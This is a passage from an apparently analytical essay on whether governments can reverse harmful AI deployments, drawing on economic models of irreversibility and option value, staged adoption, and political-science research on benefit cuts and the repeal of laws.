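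A reform can also be reversed because it leaves its opponents' power intact. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but kept the process through which lobbyists had won them, and Congress gradually put many back. Airline deregulation lasted longer. The 1978 law abolished the board that had protected airlines from competition, and the airlines reorganised around the new market. Those that could not adapt merged or went out of business, so fewer companies had an interest in restoring regulation.

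AI deployments probably vary in the same way. A chatbot that an office's staff use once a week may have no more defenders than Model Cities did, while an office that has dismissed half its staff looks more like the airlines.

People also have to notice a benefit before they will defend it. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, give the example of the stimulus Congress passed during the late-2000s recession. In its first year it paid for improvements to 22,000 miles of road but only 230 miles of new road. A year after it passed, almost two-thirds of people in a Pew survey did not believe it had created jobs. An AI system that speeds up an agency's paperwork may get just as little credit from the public.

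But a policy can survive without public support if organisations protect it. Galvin and Thurston point to the American tax deduction for charitable gifts, which dates from 1917. Most people give it little thought, but charities defend it. A vendor and an agency could protect an AI system in the same way, so a lack of public enthusiasm is only weak evidence that a government could remove it.

Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that put an American spending programme's risk of termination at 1 percent a year during its first decade, or about one in ten over the whole decade. The annual risk then slowly declines. But the figure covers programmes of every kind, and governments presumably end harmful ones more often than good ones.

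### Learning about harm by using AI

Even if governments can reverse a harmful deployment, delaying it until they know more might be safer. In 2023 a prominent open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model in which society learns about a technology's risks over time and should adopt it gradually. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed that this advice depends on how society learns.

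In Gans's model, a single government decides how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. It may also cause damage *d*, which is greater than *b*, so the government would stop people from using AI if it knew AI was harmful. At the start, the government puts the probability of harm at *μ*.

The government can discover harm from AI only by using it. If AI is harmful and the government adopts a fraction *x* of the possible uses, the government learns of the harm before the second period with probability *x*, so full adoption is certain to reveal it.

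Suppose the government can undo adoption. It then stops if it discovers harm and carries on if it does not. Full adoption in the first period is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the government values the second period compared with the first. The expected result of the first period is *b* − *μd*. The rest is the benefit in the second period, which the government collects only if AI turns out to be safe.

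The total can be positive even if *b* − *μd* is negative. A government may therefore sensibly adopt AI that it expects to do more harm than good in the first period, because it will learn whether to continue. Rearranging the formula shows that this is worthwhile if *μ* is less than (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the payoff above.)

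If the government cannot undo adoption, it bears any damage in both periods, and full adoption is worth (1 + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*). Subtracting this from the earlier total leaves *δμ*(*d* − *b*), which is the value of being able to reverse adoption. This value rises with the probability of harm and with the amount by which the damage exceeds the benefit.

Irreversible adoption can still be worth trying on a limited scale. If the government has adopted AI for a fraction *x* of uses, it discovers harm with probability *x* but can protect only the remaining 1 − *x*. The value of learning is therefore proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). This value is greatest when the government has adopted half, and falls to zero if it adopts nothing, because it learns nothing, or everything, because no uses are left to protect.

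The table shows how early adoption changes when a government has the chance to learn, compared with when it cannot. Optimists expect the benefit to exceed the average damage, and pessimists expect the opposite.

| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comes to light only through use | Stronger case for early adoption | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
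| Tests reveal harm without any use | No change | Optimists adopt less; no change for pessimists |

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that harm comes to light through use. If laboratory tests can find the harm, as Acemoglu and Lensman's approach allows, the government doesn't need to adopt AI to learn about it. Gans thinks that testing works well for products such as drugs, but less well when harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still alter how people behave once millions use it. A pause in deployment would teach regulators very little about harms like that.

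The other is that the government can stop using AI when it discovers harm. Gans compares fully reversible adoption with completely irreversible adoption, but does not explain why it would be one or the other. Coate and Morris's account of switching costs suggests that adoption itself makes reversal harder. Wider use would then give the government more evidence of harm but also make it harder to act on that evidence. Gans's model shows that being able to reverse adoption is valuable, but it cannot show that a government will keep that ability after adopting quickly.

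Gans makes other assumptions that favour correction, namely that the damage ends when use ends, that the government never receives a false alarm, and that a single decision-maker acts on bad news at once. But Michigan's unemployment agency kept making automated fraud findings after its own staff had seen problems with them. Gans also leaves out the risk that AI will concentrate economic and political power, and doubts that learning from use could guide policy on it. Such harm would be especially hard to correct because it could weaken the people who would have to correct it.

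### Institutions and resilience

A government can also reduce the harm a system does, so that failing to reverse its deployment matters less. Gans suggests investing in education and social security for people who lose work, tools against misinformation, and cybersecurity. In his model, such investments reduce *d* and therefore the value of reversal, *δμ*(*d* − *b*). If they reduced *d* below *b*, the government would no longer want to withdraw the system.

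Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put much more weight on this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), an essay announcing a new research organisation. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They want a broad range of defences against AI's risks, and call resilience the most neglected of them.

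The case for correcting harm after deployment is somewhat stronger if organisations take years to build their work around AI, because dependence should then also take years to develop, and regulators will have longer to gather evidence. A society that can absorb mistakes can wait for that evidence. For example, a hospital whose staff can still work without an AI system can switch it off for a week while somebody investigates an error.

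But an organisation that adopts slowly may also be slow to leave. Michigan took eleven years to replace MiDAS after first restricting it. Kapoor and colleagues summarise their position in four theses, none of which concerns how a government would withdraw a system that organisations had come to rely on, or who would have the authority to do it. They also warn against preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers. Once an AI system is in regular use, though, it becomes one of the arrangements people want to preserve.

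Adoption may also be faster in some places than this argument suggests. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), says that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Critical infrastructure includes services such as power and water, which nobody can shut down for long. If the paper is right, dependence is growing quickly in some of the places where a reversal would be most disruptive.

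### When the people harmed cannot fight back

The main objection to relying on later correction is that it depends on victims who know what happened to them and can act on it. Many will not know. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that a computer made the decision, let alone that it made the same mistake with a thousand other people. Victims who do know may be unable to act because they live far apart and have little money.

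Bad treatment can also discourage people from taking part in politics. Galvin and Thurston cite research by Joe Soss on welfare programmes, and by Vesla Weaver and Amy Lerman on the criminal justice system, which found that bad experiences with a policy can leave people feeling powerless. Jamila Michener found lower voter turnout and weaker local organisations in American counties where more people used Medicaid. This correlation does not prove that Medicaid caused the difference, but it is a reason to doubt that people who depend on public services will reliably organise when an algorithm mistreats them.

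The best reply is that other people can act for the victims. A court can rule on a few well-documented cases even if many other victims have stayed silent. In Michigan, lawyers and a law professor acted for the accused, who did not need to win over voters.

Patashnik and Zelizer found a similar pattern in reforms that help the general public. The direct beneficiaries rarely become an effective political force, because each gains too little. Yet some of these reforms have lasted, including airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act. Those that lasted typically changed institutions in ways that favoured the public's interest, or gave money to service providers, who then had a reason to defend the reforms. Opponents of a harmful AI system could likewise include a regulator with a duty to investigate, a professional body whose members have to correct the system's errors, or a rival vendor that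 wants the contract.

This reply is strongest when harm is severe and leaves a record. A person accused of fraud receives a letter, which she can show to a lawyer, and the lawyer can look for others who received the same one. Even then, correction can take years, as it did in Michigan. The reply is much weaker when an AI system makes millions of decisions slightly worse, because nobody loses enough to sue and the harm may appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions. The agency that runs the system can usually best make that comparison, but it may have little desire to know the result.

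## The case that terms set before deployment decide the outcome

How hard a system is to remove depends partly on choices that officials make before anyone uses it. They decide whether to keep some of the staff who did the work by hand, and whether to require records that any software can read or accept the vendor's own format. Michigan's unemployment agency laid off staff before it switched on MiDAS, giving up its fallback before it knew how the software would perform. A government doesn't have to foresee every harm, or overcome organised supporters of the system later, if the terms it sets at the start leave it able to stop using it.

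### What an open choice is worth

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until better information arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that waits to build on wild land can act on what it later learns about the land's value, but once it builds, it cannot restore the land. An analyst who ignores this difference will understate the case for waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion from plans for a ring road through public forests around Paris. He found that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk.

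Arrow and Fisher's conclusion still allows governments to take an irreversible step if its benefits outweigh the value of keeping their options open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to judging environmental projects, adds that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty.

A government may also be able to stop an AI deployment after starting it. Suppose a system produces a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 40 percent chance that it also causes harm of 40 in the second. The government will find out before the second period whether the system is harmful.

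- If the agency deploys the system and can withdraw it in time, it gets the first 10 for certain and the second 10 only if the system is safe. Deploying is worth 10 + 6 = 16.
- If it deploys the system and cannot withdraw it, it gets 20 but suffers an average harm of 16. Deploying is worth 4.
- If it waits for one period, it loses the first 10 and then starts only if the system is safe. Waiting is worth 6.

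Waiting is therefore better than a deployment the agency cannot undo, but worse than one it can. If withdrawal would succeed with probability *p*, deploying is worth 4 + 12*p*, which is more than the value of waiting, 6, when *p* is above one in six.

A one-in-six threshold is low, but it rises quickly with the size of the harm. If the possible harm were 100, an irreversible deployment would be worth −20, and the agency should deploy only if withdrawal had at least a 72 percent chance of success. If the harm were 20, even an irreversible deployment would be worth 12, so the agency should deploy whatever the chance of withdrawal. Estimates of the harm can therefore matter more than option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but affected the decision much less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the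 world.

The example also assumes that withdrawal costs nothing, but Coate and Morris's model suggests that this will not hold once users have adapted. If withdrawing the system costs more than 25, the agency would have done better to wait. Even if deploying the system was a mistake, the agency should still withdraw it if it proves harmful and withdrawal costs up to 30, because keeping it would lose 30.

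The case for waiting disappears if only use reveals the harm, as in Gans's model, because an agency that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Starting in the second period would lose 6 on average, so the agency never starts, and waiting is worth 0. Deploying in the first period is worth 4, even if the deployment is irreversible. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* makes a similar point about genetically modified organisms, since releasing them may be the only way to learn what they do.

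Fisher and Hanemann thought in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that such cases were less common than they seem. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the plants in a forest without clearing it. AI systems raise both kinds of uncertainty. A laboratory test can show that a hiring tool marks down qualified women, but it is less likely to reveal the changes in behaviour that worried Gans.

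### Why the risk of getting stuck favours gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every sector begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that secondary schools may be unable to give up ChatGPT even if it has clearly harmed students' learning.

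The harm, if there is any, appears at an unpredictable date, and each year without it makes society more confident that the technology is safe. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the technology when

gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. *K* is the loss if the sector could not switch back, which equals the value of the old technology plus the damage from the new one, minus the new one's output.

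If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, which would make the right-hand side zero. Society should then use the new technology wherever it was better than the old one. The argument for gradual adoption in this model therefore depends on the chance of being unable to switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate their model with a 20 percent chance of harm, which would take 20 years on average to appear, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector. Lowering the chance that a sector cannot switch back to 25 percent brings full adoption forward by nearly ten years under the same formula, so making it easier to switch back is a reason to use a technology sooner.

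In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. The model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters little if the gains will keep growing for a long time. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

These dates are a poor guide to how fast governments should adopt AI. The two technologies in the example start out equally good, so switching gains nothing at first. In the 2.6 percent case, under the formula, every sector waits about 18 years. An AI system that already does a job much better than the old method would justify an earlier start. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt, and that each sector's chance of getting stuck is fixed, though contracts and staffing decisions can change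 it.

The model is more useful for deciding where to begin. If AI could do more damage in some sectors than in others, its use should start in the safest ones and spread as confidence grows. Firms may not follow this order, because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be the first to adopt AI even though it should be the last.

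A uniform tax would delay every sector without changing the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting it until a set date and leaving the others free to choose. They prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind is better than no regulation. But the regulator needs a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous, and for a general-purpose AI model it may have to classify uses rather than industries.

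### Terms that keep a choice open

Staged access means letting a few users in first and admitting more only if the results are good. It helps most when harm appears only in use but a little use is enough to reveal it. For example, an agency might run the system described earlier in a tenth of its offices during the first period and learn whether it is harmful. Even if those offices could never give it up, the agency could still decide freely about the rest.

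| Choice in the first period | Agency can withdraw the system | Agency cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy in every office | 16 | 4 |
| Deploy in a tenth of offices | 7 | 5.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

When the agency cannot withdraw the system, the trial offices contribute 0.4 and the others 5.4. Staged access is the best of the three choices if exit is impossible. If exit is easy, most offices miss a period of benefits and gain nothing by waiting. But a trial is worth only 0.4 if it reveals nothing, perhaps because the harm appears only when millions of people use the system.

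Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied cases between these extremes. In their model, more use improves the chance of learning, and information may also arrive from elsewhere. They found that partial use is often the best choice, whereas a decision-maker who can learn only by waiting should generally go ahead in full or not at all. A trial can also reduce the total commitment, because someone who would lose too much by waiting would otherwise have gone ahead in full.

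Choosing the first users is difficult. Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning favours starting where the possible damage is smallest, but the results there may reveal little about other places. A regulator would not learn much about a chatbot's effects on lonely teenagers from its first year of use by adult office workers.

Limits on scale can cap, for example, the number of users or the share of cases a system may decide. *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) finds that irreversibility generally favours smaller projects, although changes in costs over time can reverse this. A limit can also protect a regulator that knows less than the company. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) recommends letting a company experiment freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator adjusts as it learns.

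A tax on each additional step of deployment would be less safe than a hard limit. A company that has seen no disaster may grow more confident with each step and continue past the point where the regulator would have stopped. The danger is greatest when the harm is rare and extreme, because there may be no small accidents to give warning. A hard limit on use also restricts how many people come to depend on the system before anyone knows whether it is safe, which is a political advantage that the model doesn't include.

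Keeping alternatives, such as employees who still handle some cases by hand, makes withdrawal easier and more likely to succeed. In the first example, a fallback that raised the chance of successful withdrawal from 10 to 30 percent would raise the value of deploying from 5.2 to 7.6. Waiting is worth 6, so the agency would do better to deploy if maintaining the fallback reduced that value by less than 1.6. The employees who handle cases by hand may also notice the harm first. In Hila's model, widespread use of AI eventually weakens people's ability to judge its output, so errors spread unnoticed. People who still do the work themselves are more likely to catch them.

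Finally, somebody has to be responsible for using the option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites research showing that a series of decisions counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act, limited losses and a real decision to make later. A pilot that nobody has the power to end does not meet these conditions.

A law could give a named official the power to stop the system and require her to decide by a certain date whether it should continue. The duty to decide matters as much as the power to stop the system, because Weaver's account of blame avoidance suggests that an official who is free to postpone the question will do so. She also needs investigators and access to the system's records before the launch. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments will probably be too late if they start building this capacity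 only when the risks are unmistakable.

### Deployers gain from making exit costly

The people who could put these terms in place often have reasons not to. In Coate and Morris's model, users will pay more to keep a tool when leaving it is expensive, so a vendor can charge more at renewal if its customers have no other way to do the work. An agency head who promised savings can deliver them faster by dismissing the staff who could take over if the system were withdrawn. Politicians who believe in a system may also want lock-in if they expect their successors to end it.

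Even adopters who don't want to trap anyone will keep too few alternatives. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a decision-maker who weighs AI's immediate benefit against the loss of people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. That ability is worth more to society than to the decision-maker because others also benefit from it. Whenever AI erodes the ability, the decision-maker therefore uses more AI than is best for society, although moderate use can still benefit both.

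Someone other than the deployer, such as a legislature, finance ministry or regulator, should set the terms of a deployment. They have the most influence before the contract is signed, when the vendor still wants the sale. They could also tax the risk that the deployment can't be reversed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the ideal tax on a sector rises with the probability that it will be unable to stop using the technology, so a firm that can prove it could stop easily ought to pay less. Such a tax would be hard to apply to a government agency, which would pay it with public money, and the regulator would have to measure a risk that firms have an incentive to understate.

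Deployers' better argument is that easy exit discourages useful investment. A hospital may not retrain its nurses for a system that a regulator could remove next year. But this effect has to be large to outweigh the benefit of being able to stop. If fear of withdrawal halved the system's yield in the first example to 5 in each period, a reversible deployment would still be worth 8, compared with 6 for waiting and 4 for an irreversible deployment with the full yield.

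### Later governments can repeal the terms

A legislature can usually repeal a law that an earlier one passed. By the time a limit or deadline takes effect, the system may have millions of users, and the government may prefer to change the law rather than enforce it. In that case, terms set in advance would only postpone the conflict between the people who depend on the system and the people it harms.

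One reply is to choose terms that later governments will have no reason to abandon. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a cap on how much a technology can expand in each period, with the cap adjusted as evidence arrives. They show that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, only this one is time-consistent, meaning that a regulator reconsidering it at any later date would find no rule that always does at least as well and sometimes better. The regulator would therefore keep the cap even without having committed to it in advance.

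In the model, the regulator's evidence can change but its aims stay fixed. A new government, however, may care less about the harm or more about the company's donations. Expansion is also irreversible in the model, so the cap can stop a technology from growing but cannot shrink it.

Advance terms can make deploying better than waiting even if they are likely to fail. Suppose that in the first example the terms guarantee withdrawal unless a later government repeals them, and that repeal makes withdrawal impossible. Deploying with these terms is better than waiting if the chance of repeal is below about 83 percent. If the possible harm is 100 instead of 40, the chance of repeal has to be below about 28 percent. The risk of repeal is therefore a much stronger objection to relying on advance terms when the harm could be severe.

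Politicians are also most likely to repeal terms where those terms matter most, because a deployment with many supporters gives them the strongest reason to let it continue. Some terms may survive because they create supporters of their own. A requirement to process a tenth of an agency's claims by hand gives employees jobs to protect, and a requirement to keep a second vendor gives that vendor a contract to protect. A statutory deadline creates no such supporters, so its survival depends on people who remember why the legislature set it.

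## What benefit cuts and repealed laws show about blame and timing

If politicians leave harmful systems in place because they fear angering the people who depend on them, voters should punish governments that take something away, and policies should become harder to undo as they age. Most AI deployments are too recent to test either claim, but governments have cut benefits and repealed laws for generations, and political scientists have measured the results.

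### How voters respond to benefit cuts

Early research gave mixed results on whether benefit cuts lose votes. In 2008 Klaus Armingeon and Nathalie Giger found that cuts hurt a government only if they became an issue in the election campaign. In 2011 Giger and Moira Nelson found that religious and liberal parties could gain votes by cutting benefits, and that cuts made no difference to other parties. Two years later, Gijs Schumacher and colleagues found that social democrats and Christian democrats lost votes.

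All three teams measured cuts by the replacement rate, which is a benefit as a share of an average worker's wage. In *Risky business?*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) argued that this rate is a poor guide to what governments do. It falls when wages rise and benefits stay the same, even though nobody has cut anything and voters may well be pleased with the economy. It also misses many real cuts, such as a shorter limit on how long people can claim. Some pension cuts take effect decades after the vote, when a different government is in office.

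Lee and colleagues instead recorded changes to pension and unemployment benefit laws in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014. They looked at 13 aspects of each scheme, including the size of the benefit, how long it lasted and who qualified, and classed each change as a cut or an expansion. In 1995, for example, Britain halved the maximum duration of unemployment insurance benefit to six months and raised women's pension age from 60 to 65, and both counted as cuts.

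They then compared the number of cuts and expansions each year with the governing parties' average poll support the following year. They allowed for economic growth, inflation, unemployment and the time since the last election, and in Denmark also for the number of parties in the cabinet. The table shows how many percentage points support moved after one cut or expansion.

| | One cut | One expansion |
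|---|---|---|
| British pensions | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| British unemployment benefits | −0.6 | +2.3 |
| Danish pensions | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Danish unemployment benefits | −0.1 (no clear effect) | −0.6 |

Governments could offset the damage from benefit cuts by expanding benefits in the same year. A British government that made one cut and one expansion to pensions lost about half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. With the same combination in unemployment benefits, it gained 1.7 points, and with two cuts and one expansion it still gained 1.1. A Danish government that made one pension cut and two expansions gained 1.4 points.

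Danish unemployment benefits were the exception. Cuts had no clear effect on support, and expansions reduced it. Lee and colleagues suggest that Danes may have thought the benefits were already generous and further increases were a waste of money, but did not test this explanation.

In three of the four comparisons, Lee and colleagues found no reliable difference between how much cuts reduced support and how much expansions raised it. In the fourth, on British unemployment benefits, expansions raised support more than cuts reduced it, although there were few expansions to study. If voters had a strong negativity bias, cuts should have had the larger effect.

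This is evidence against a simple version of Pierson's and Weaver's argument, but voters may still dislike losses more than they like gains. Governments may make cuts through technical changes that few people notice, and expansions through changes that everybody can see. Voters would then react about equally to a large hidden loss and a small visible gain. A government withdrawing a popular chatbot could not hide the loss, so it might lose more support than these figures suggest.

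The estimates are also less certain than they look. A slightly longer waiting period and a drastic reduction in payments each count as one cut. The figures in the table are based on 53 years of British data and 49 years of Danish data. Lee and colleagues calculated the margins of error by grouping the British years by governing party, but two parties are too few for that method to be reliable. They also calculated the effect of combining cuts with expansions by adding the separate effects, though they got much the same predictions from a model in which one could alter the effect of the other.

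Still, the results give some support to the idea that compensation can make reversal politically possible. An agency that removed an AI system and shortened waiting times in the same year might lose little support overall. But the people who lost the system might not be the ones who gained from the shorter waits, and national polls cannot show whether a small group that lost a lot stayed angry.

### From polls to elections

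A fall in the polls matters less if voters have forgotten the reason by election day. In *The electoral consequences of welfare state changes*, Ahrens and Bandau (2023) studied 484 cases of a party serving in government and then facing an election, across 20 European countries between 1970 and 2019. They measured changes in social spending, benefit generosity and, for five countries, the law. They found practically no evidence that parties lost votes after cuts or gained them after expansions.

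Ahrens and Bandau also examined the cases where voters seemed most likely to punish governments: left-wing parties, governments in which voters could easily tell who was responsible, cuts made without pressure on the budget, and changes made shortly before an election. None of these conditions had a consistent effect.

Both sets of results could be right if voters do react, but not for long enough to affect most elections. Lee and colleagues point out that a government that is down in the polls for a year may still abandon further cuts or reshuffle its cabinet. If the anger does fade, a minister who wanted to withdraw an AI system would do better to act early in the term.

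Another explanation is that governments avoid the cuts that voters would punish most. The record would then contain mainly cuts that politicians expected to survive, which would make cutting look safer than it is. Ahrens and Bandau accept that this could happen, and they expect a government that halved pensions to suffer badly. But they reply that governments have no such reason to avoid popular expansions, which did not win votes either.

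Voters can also change their minds about a policy to stay in line with their party. Ahrens and Bandau cite research by Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard on two Danish parties that unexpectedly announced cuts to unemployment benefits and an early retirement scheme. The parties' supporters quickly became more willing to accept cuts. If a governing party turned against an AI deployment, many of its voters might do the same, particularly those who rarely used the system.

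This research suggests that politicians can impose ordinary losses with less electoral risk than Pierson's argument implies. Restricting one use of an AI product would probably be an ordinary loss. Withdrawing a service that half the population uses every day would be closer to halving pensions, and past elections offer little evidence about a loss that large.

### When laws are most at risk

The claim that policies become harder to undo as they age is about the hazard rate, which is the risk of being undone at each age. For laws, the hazard rate is the share of laws in force at the start of a period that the legislature repeals during that period. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws and repeals 21 of them over the next three terms.

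| Term after enactment | Laws in force at the start | Laws repealed | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Second | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |
| Third | 84 | 5 | 6% |

Some laws are still repealed in the third term, but a law that has lasted that long is less likely to be repealed than it was in the second.

Political scientist Jordan Ragusa found a similar pattern in landmark US laws enacted between 1951 and 2006. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010) explains his finding that the risk of repeal rose over the first five two-year Congresses after enactment, peaked at about ten years, and then fell steadily. Ragusa called the early period a "policy reversal window of opportunity". Good Authority, a political science site, put the peak he found at about 13 percent per Congress and the risk after 40 years at perhaps 3 percent.

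Ragusa's window resembles the correction window for an AI deployment, but it is the period when Congress was most likely to repeal a law, whether or not the law had done any harm.

The timing is different for government agencies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of termination peaked at five years. They argued that politicians close an agency only after learning about it, which would explain why the risk is low at first. They also found that Congress and presidents closed fewer agencies when the deficit was high, as one would expect if closing an agency costs money. A government short of money might likewise keep a harmful AI system because it could not afford to hire people to replace it.

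Ragusa's peak of 13 percent overstates how often Congress ends a law completely, because he counted a law as repealed if Congress repealed even one of its provisions.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 shows how much difference it makes to count partial repeals. One section required businesses to file a tax form for any supplier they paid more than $600. Repealing that section alone would have counted as repeal in Ragusa's data. He estimated that the act had 1,300 provisions and that a coming Congress had a 52 to 69 percent chance of repealing at least one, depending on who won the next elections. He warned that much of that probability came from the act's size. He thought Congress was unlikely to repeal the whole act, which would have been closer to reversing an AI deployment.

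### Who repeals laws, and why

Partisan politics explains much of the timing of repeal. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) identified 89 major repeals by the US Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per Congress. No official list of repeals exists, so they searched old newspapers and works of history.

*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015) reports that Congress was most likely to repeal laws when the majority party was united and had recently won power after a long time in the minority. Such a party has many of its rivals' laws to undo, and it has often campaigned on undoing them. Congress was also more likely to repeal tax laws, and it often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

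The Republican majority that took office in 1995 met both conditions. In Ragusa and Birkhead's model, a typical increase in the party's unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208 percent increase). More unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

Between 1995 and 2000, Republican Congresses repealed the national speed limit, the Glass-Steagall restrictions on banks, and Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families. The last two dated from the 1930s, so an old law can still be repealed even when its hazard rate is low. Millions of families had depended on the cash benefit, but their dependence did not protect it because they were poor and had little political power.

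Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* gives three reasons why repealing a law is harder than passing one. Lawmakers writing a new law can adjust it and trade favours until they have a majority, but a repeal vote is a choice between the current law and the situation before it, which leaves little to bargain over. By then, the law may also have created groups that will fight to keep it. Finally, the party that passed the law will defend it as part of its record, even if it works badly. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted bills from a 60-year period into five types, and repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

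They also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix problems. Evidence that a law was doing damage mattered less than whether its opponents had won power. This is a serious problem for the view that governments can correct harm after deployment. If the same is true of AI, a harmful system might stay in use for years under the party that introduced it, then be shut down soon after that party loses an election, with no new evidence about the harm.

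But formal repeal is only one way to correct a policy. Courts can strike down a law, agencies can rewrite the rules that put it into effect, and Congress can amend it or stop funding it. Ragusa and Birkhead's count leaves out these corrections, which may depend more on evidence of harm than repeals do. Michigan's courts and federal officials, for example, dealt with MiDAS without waiting for a new party to take power.

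### Two American health care laws

The average pattern does not fit the two best-known attempts to repeal an American health care law well. In 1989 Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which made older people pay for their own new drug benefit. The Affordable Care Act survived a much longer campaign. Republicans spent six years promising to repeal it and held more than fifty symbolic votes against it, as Ragusa and Birkhead describe in *Congress in Reverse*. In 2017 they controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress but still failed to repeal most of it.

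According to Ragusa's hazard rates, the first law should have been fairly safe from repeal because it was only a year old, while the second was approaching the age of greatest risk. The difference in who would lose from repealing each law explains the outcomes better than their ages do.

Congress repealed the Medicare law before many older people had come to rely on its new benefits. The richest older people already faced the extra charge, so repeal removed a loss for them.

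By 2017, repealing the Affordable Care Act could have taken insurance away from people who had gained it through the act, which gave states federal money to extend Medicaid to more people. Repeal has become politically riskier since then. Ragusa notes that Idaho, Utah, Nebraska, Oklahoma, North Carolina and South Dakota have all expanded Medicaid since 2020. These are largely Republican states, so Republican politicians who attack the expansion now threaten the coverage of more of their own voters.

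Republicans did reduce the Affordable Care Act's penalty for being uninsured to zero. This removed a burden on people and left most of the act's benefits in place. A government could treat an AI system the same way, for example by ending its power to impose fines while keeping the part that answers routine questions.

*Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) compares the fight over the Affordable Care Act with two other major repeal campaigns. One ended Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, in 1933, fourteen years after the states had ratified it. In the other, opponents have tried since the late 1940s, without success, to repeal a section of the Taft-Hartley Act that lets states restrict the power of trade unions. In all three, opinion was intense and divided along similar geographic lines, with rural states mostly on one side and urban states on the other.

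That division gave opponents places to continue the fight. American states can pass their own laws, bring lawsuits, or enforce a national policy half-heartedly. Mayhew and Yan conclude that an act of Congress can be "just a first draft". A national decision to withdraw an AI system should be similarly open to revision if some states want to keep the system. If support and opposition were spread evenly across the country, neither side would have states where it could continue the fight in this way.

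### Whether age itself protects a law

Ragusa's falling hazard rate may reflect the early repeal of weak laws rather than laws becoming entrenched. Suppose a legislature passes 50 fragile laws, each with a constant 20 percent risk of repeal in every term, and 50 sturdy laws, each with a constant 2 percent risk. The average risk among surviving laws would fall as the fragile ones were repealed, even though no law became safer with time.

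In the first term, the average risk of repeal is 11 percent. After five terms, about 16 fragile laws and 45 sturdy ones remain, and the average risk is below 7 percent. After ten terms, it is about 4 percent. The average falls because the legislature has repealed most of the fragile laws, but a researcher who looked only at the averages could conclude that laws become safer as they age.

This selection problem matters for AI. If age itself protects a deployment, officials have to reverse a harmful one before it becomes too entrenched to remove. If old systems survive only because they are more useful or less harmful, delay does less damage, because an old system that turned out to be harmful would be no harder to remove than a new one.

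But selection cannot explain the whole pattern. In the example, the average risk can only fall, whereas in Ragusa's data it rises for ten years before falling, so something must make young laws more vulnerable as they age. One possible reason is Carpenter and Lewis's, that politicians need time to learn. Another is that the party that passed a law usually takes some years to lose power.

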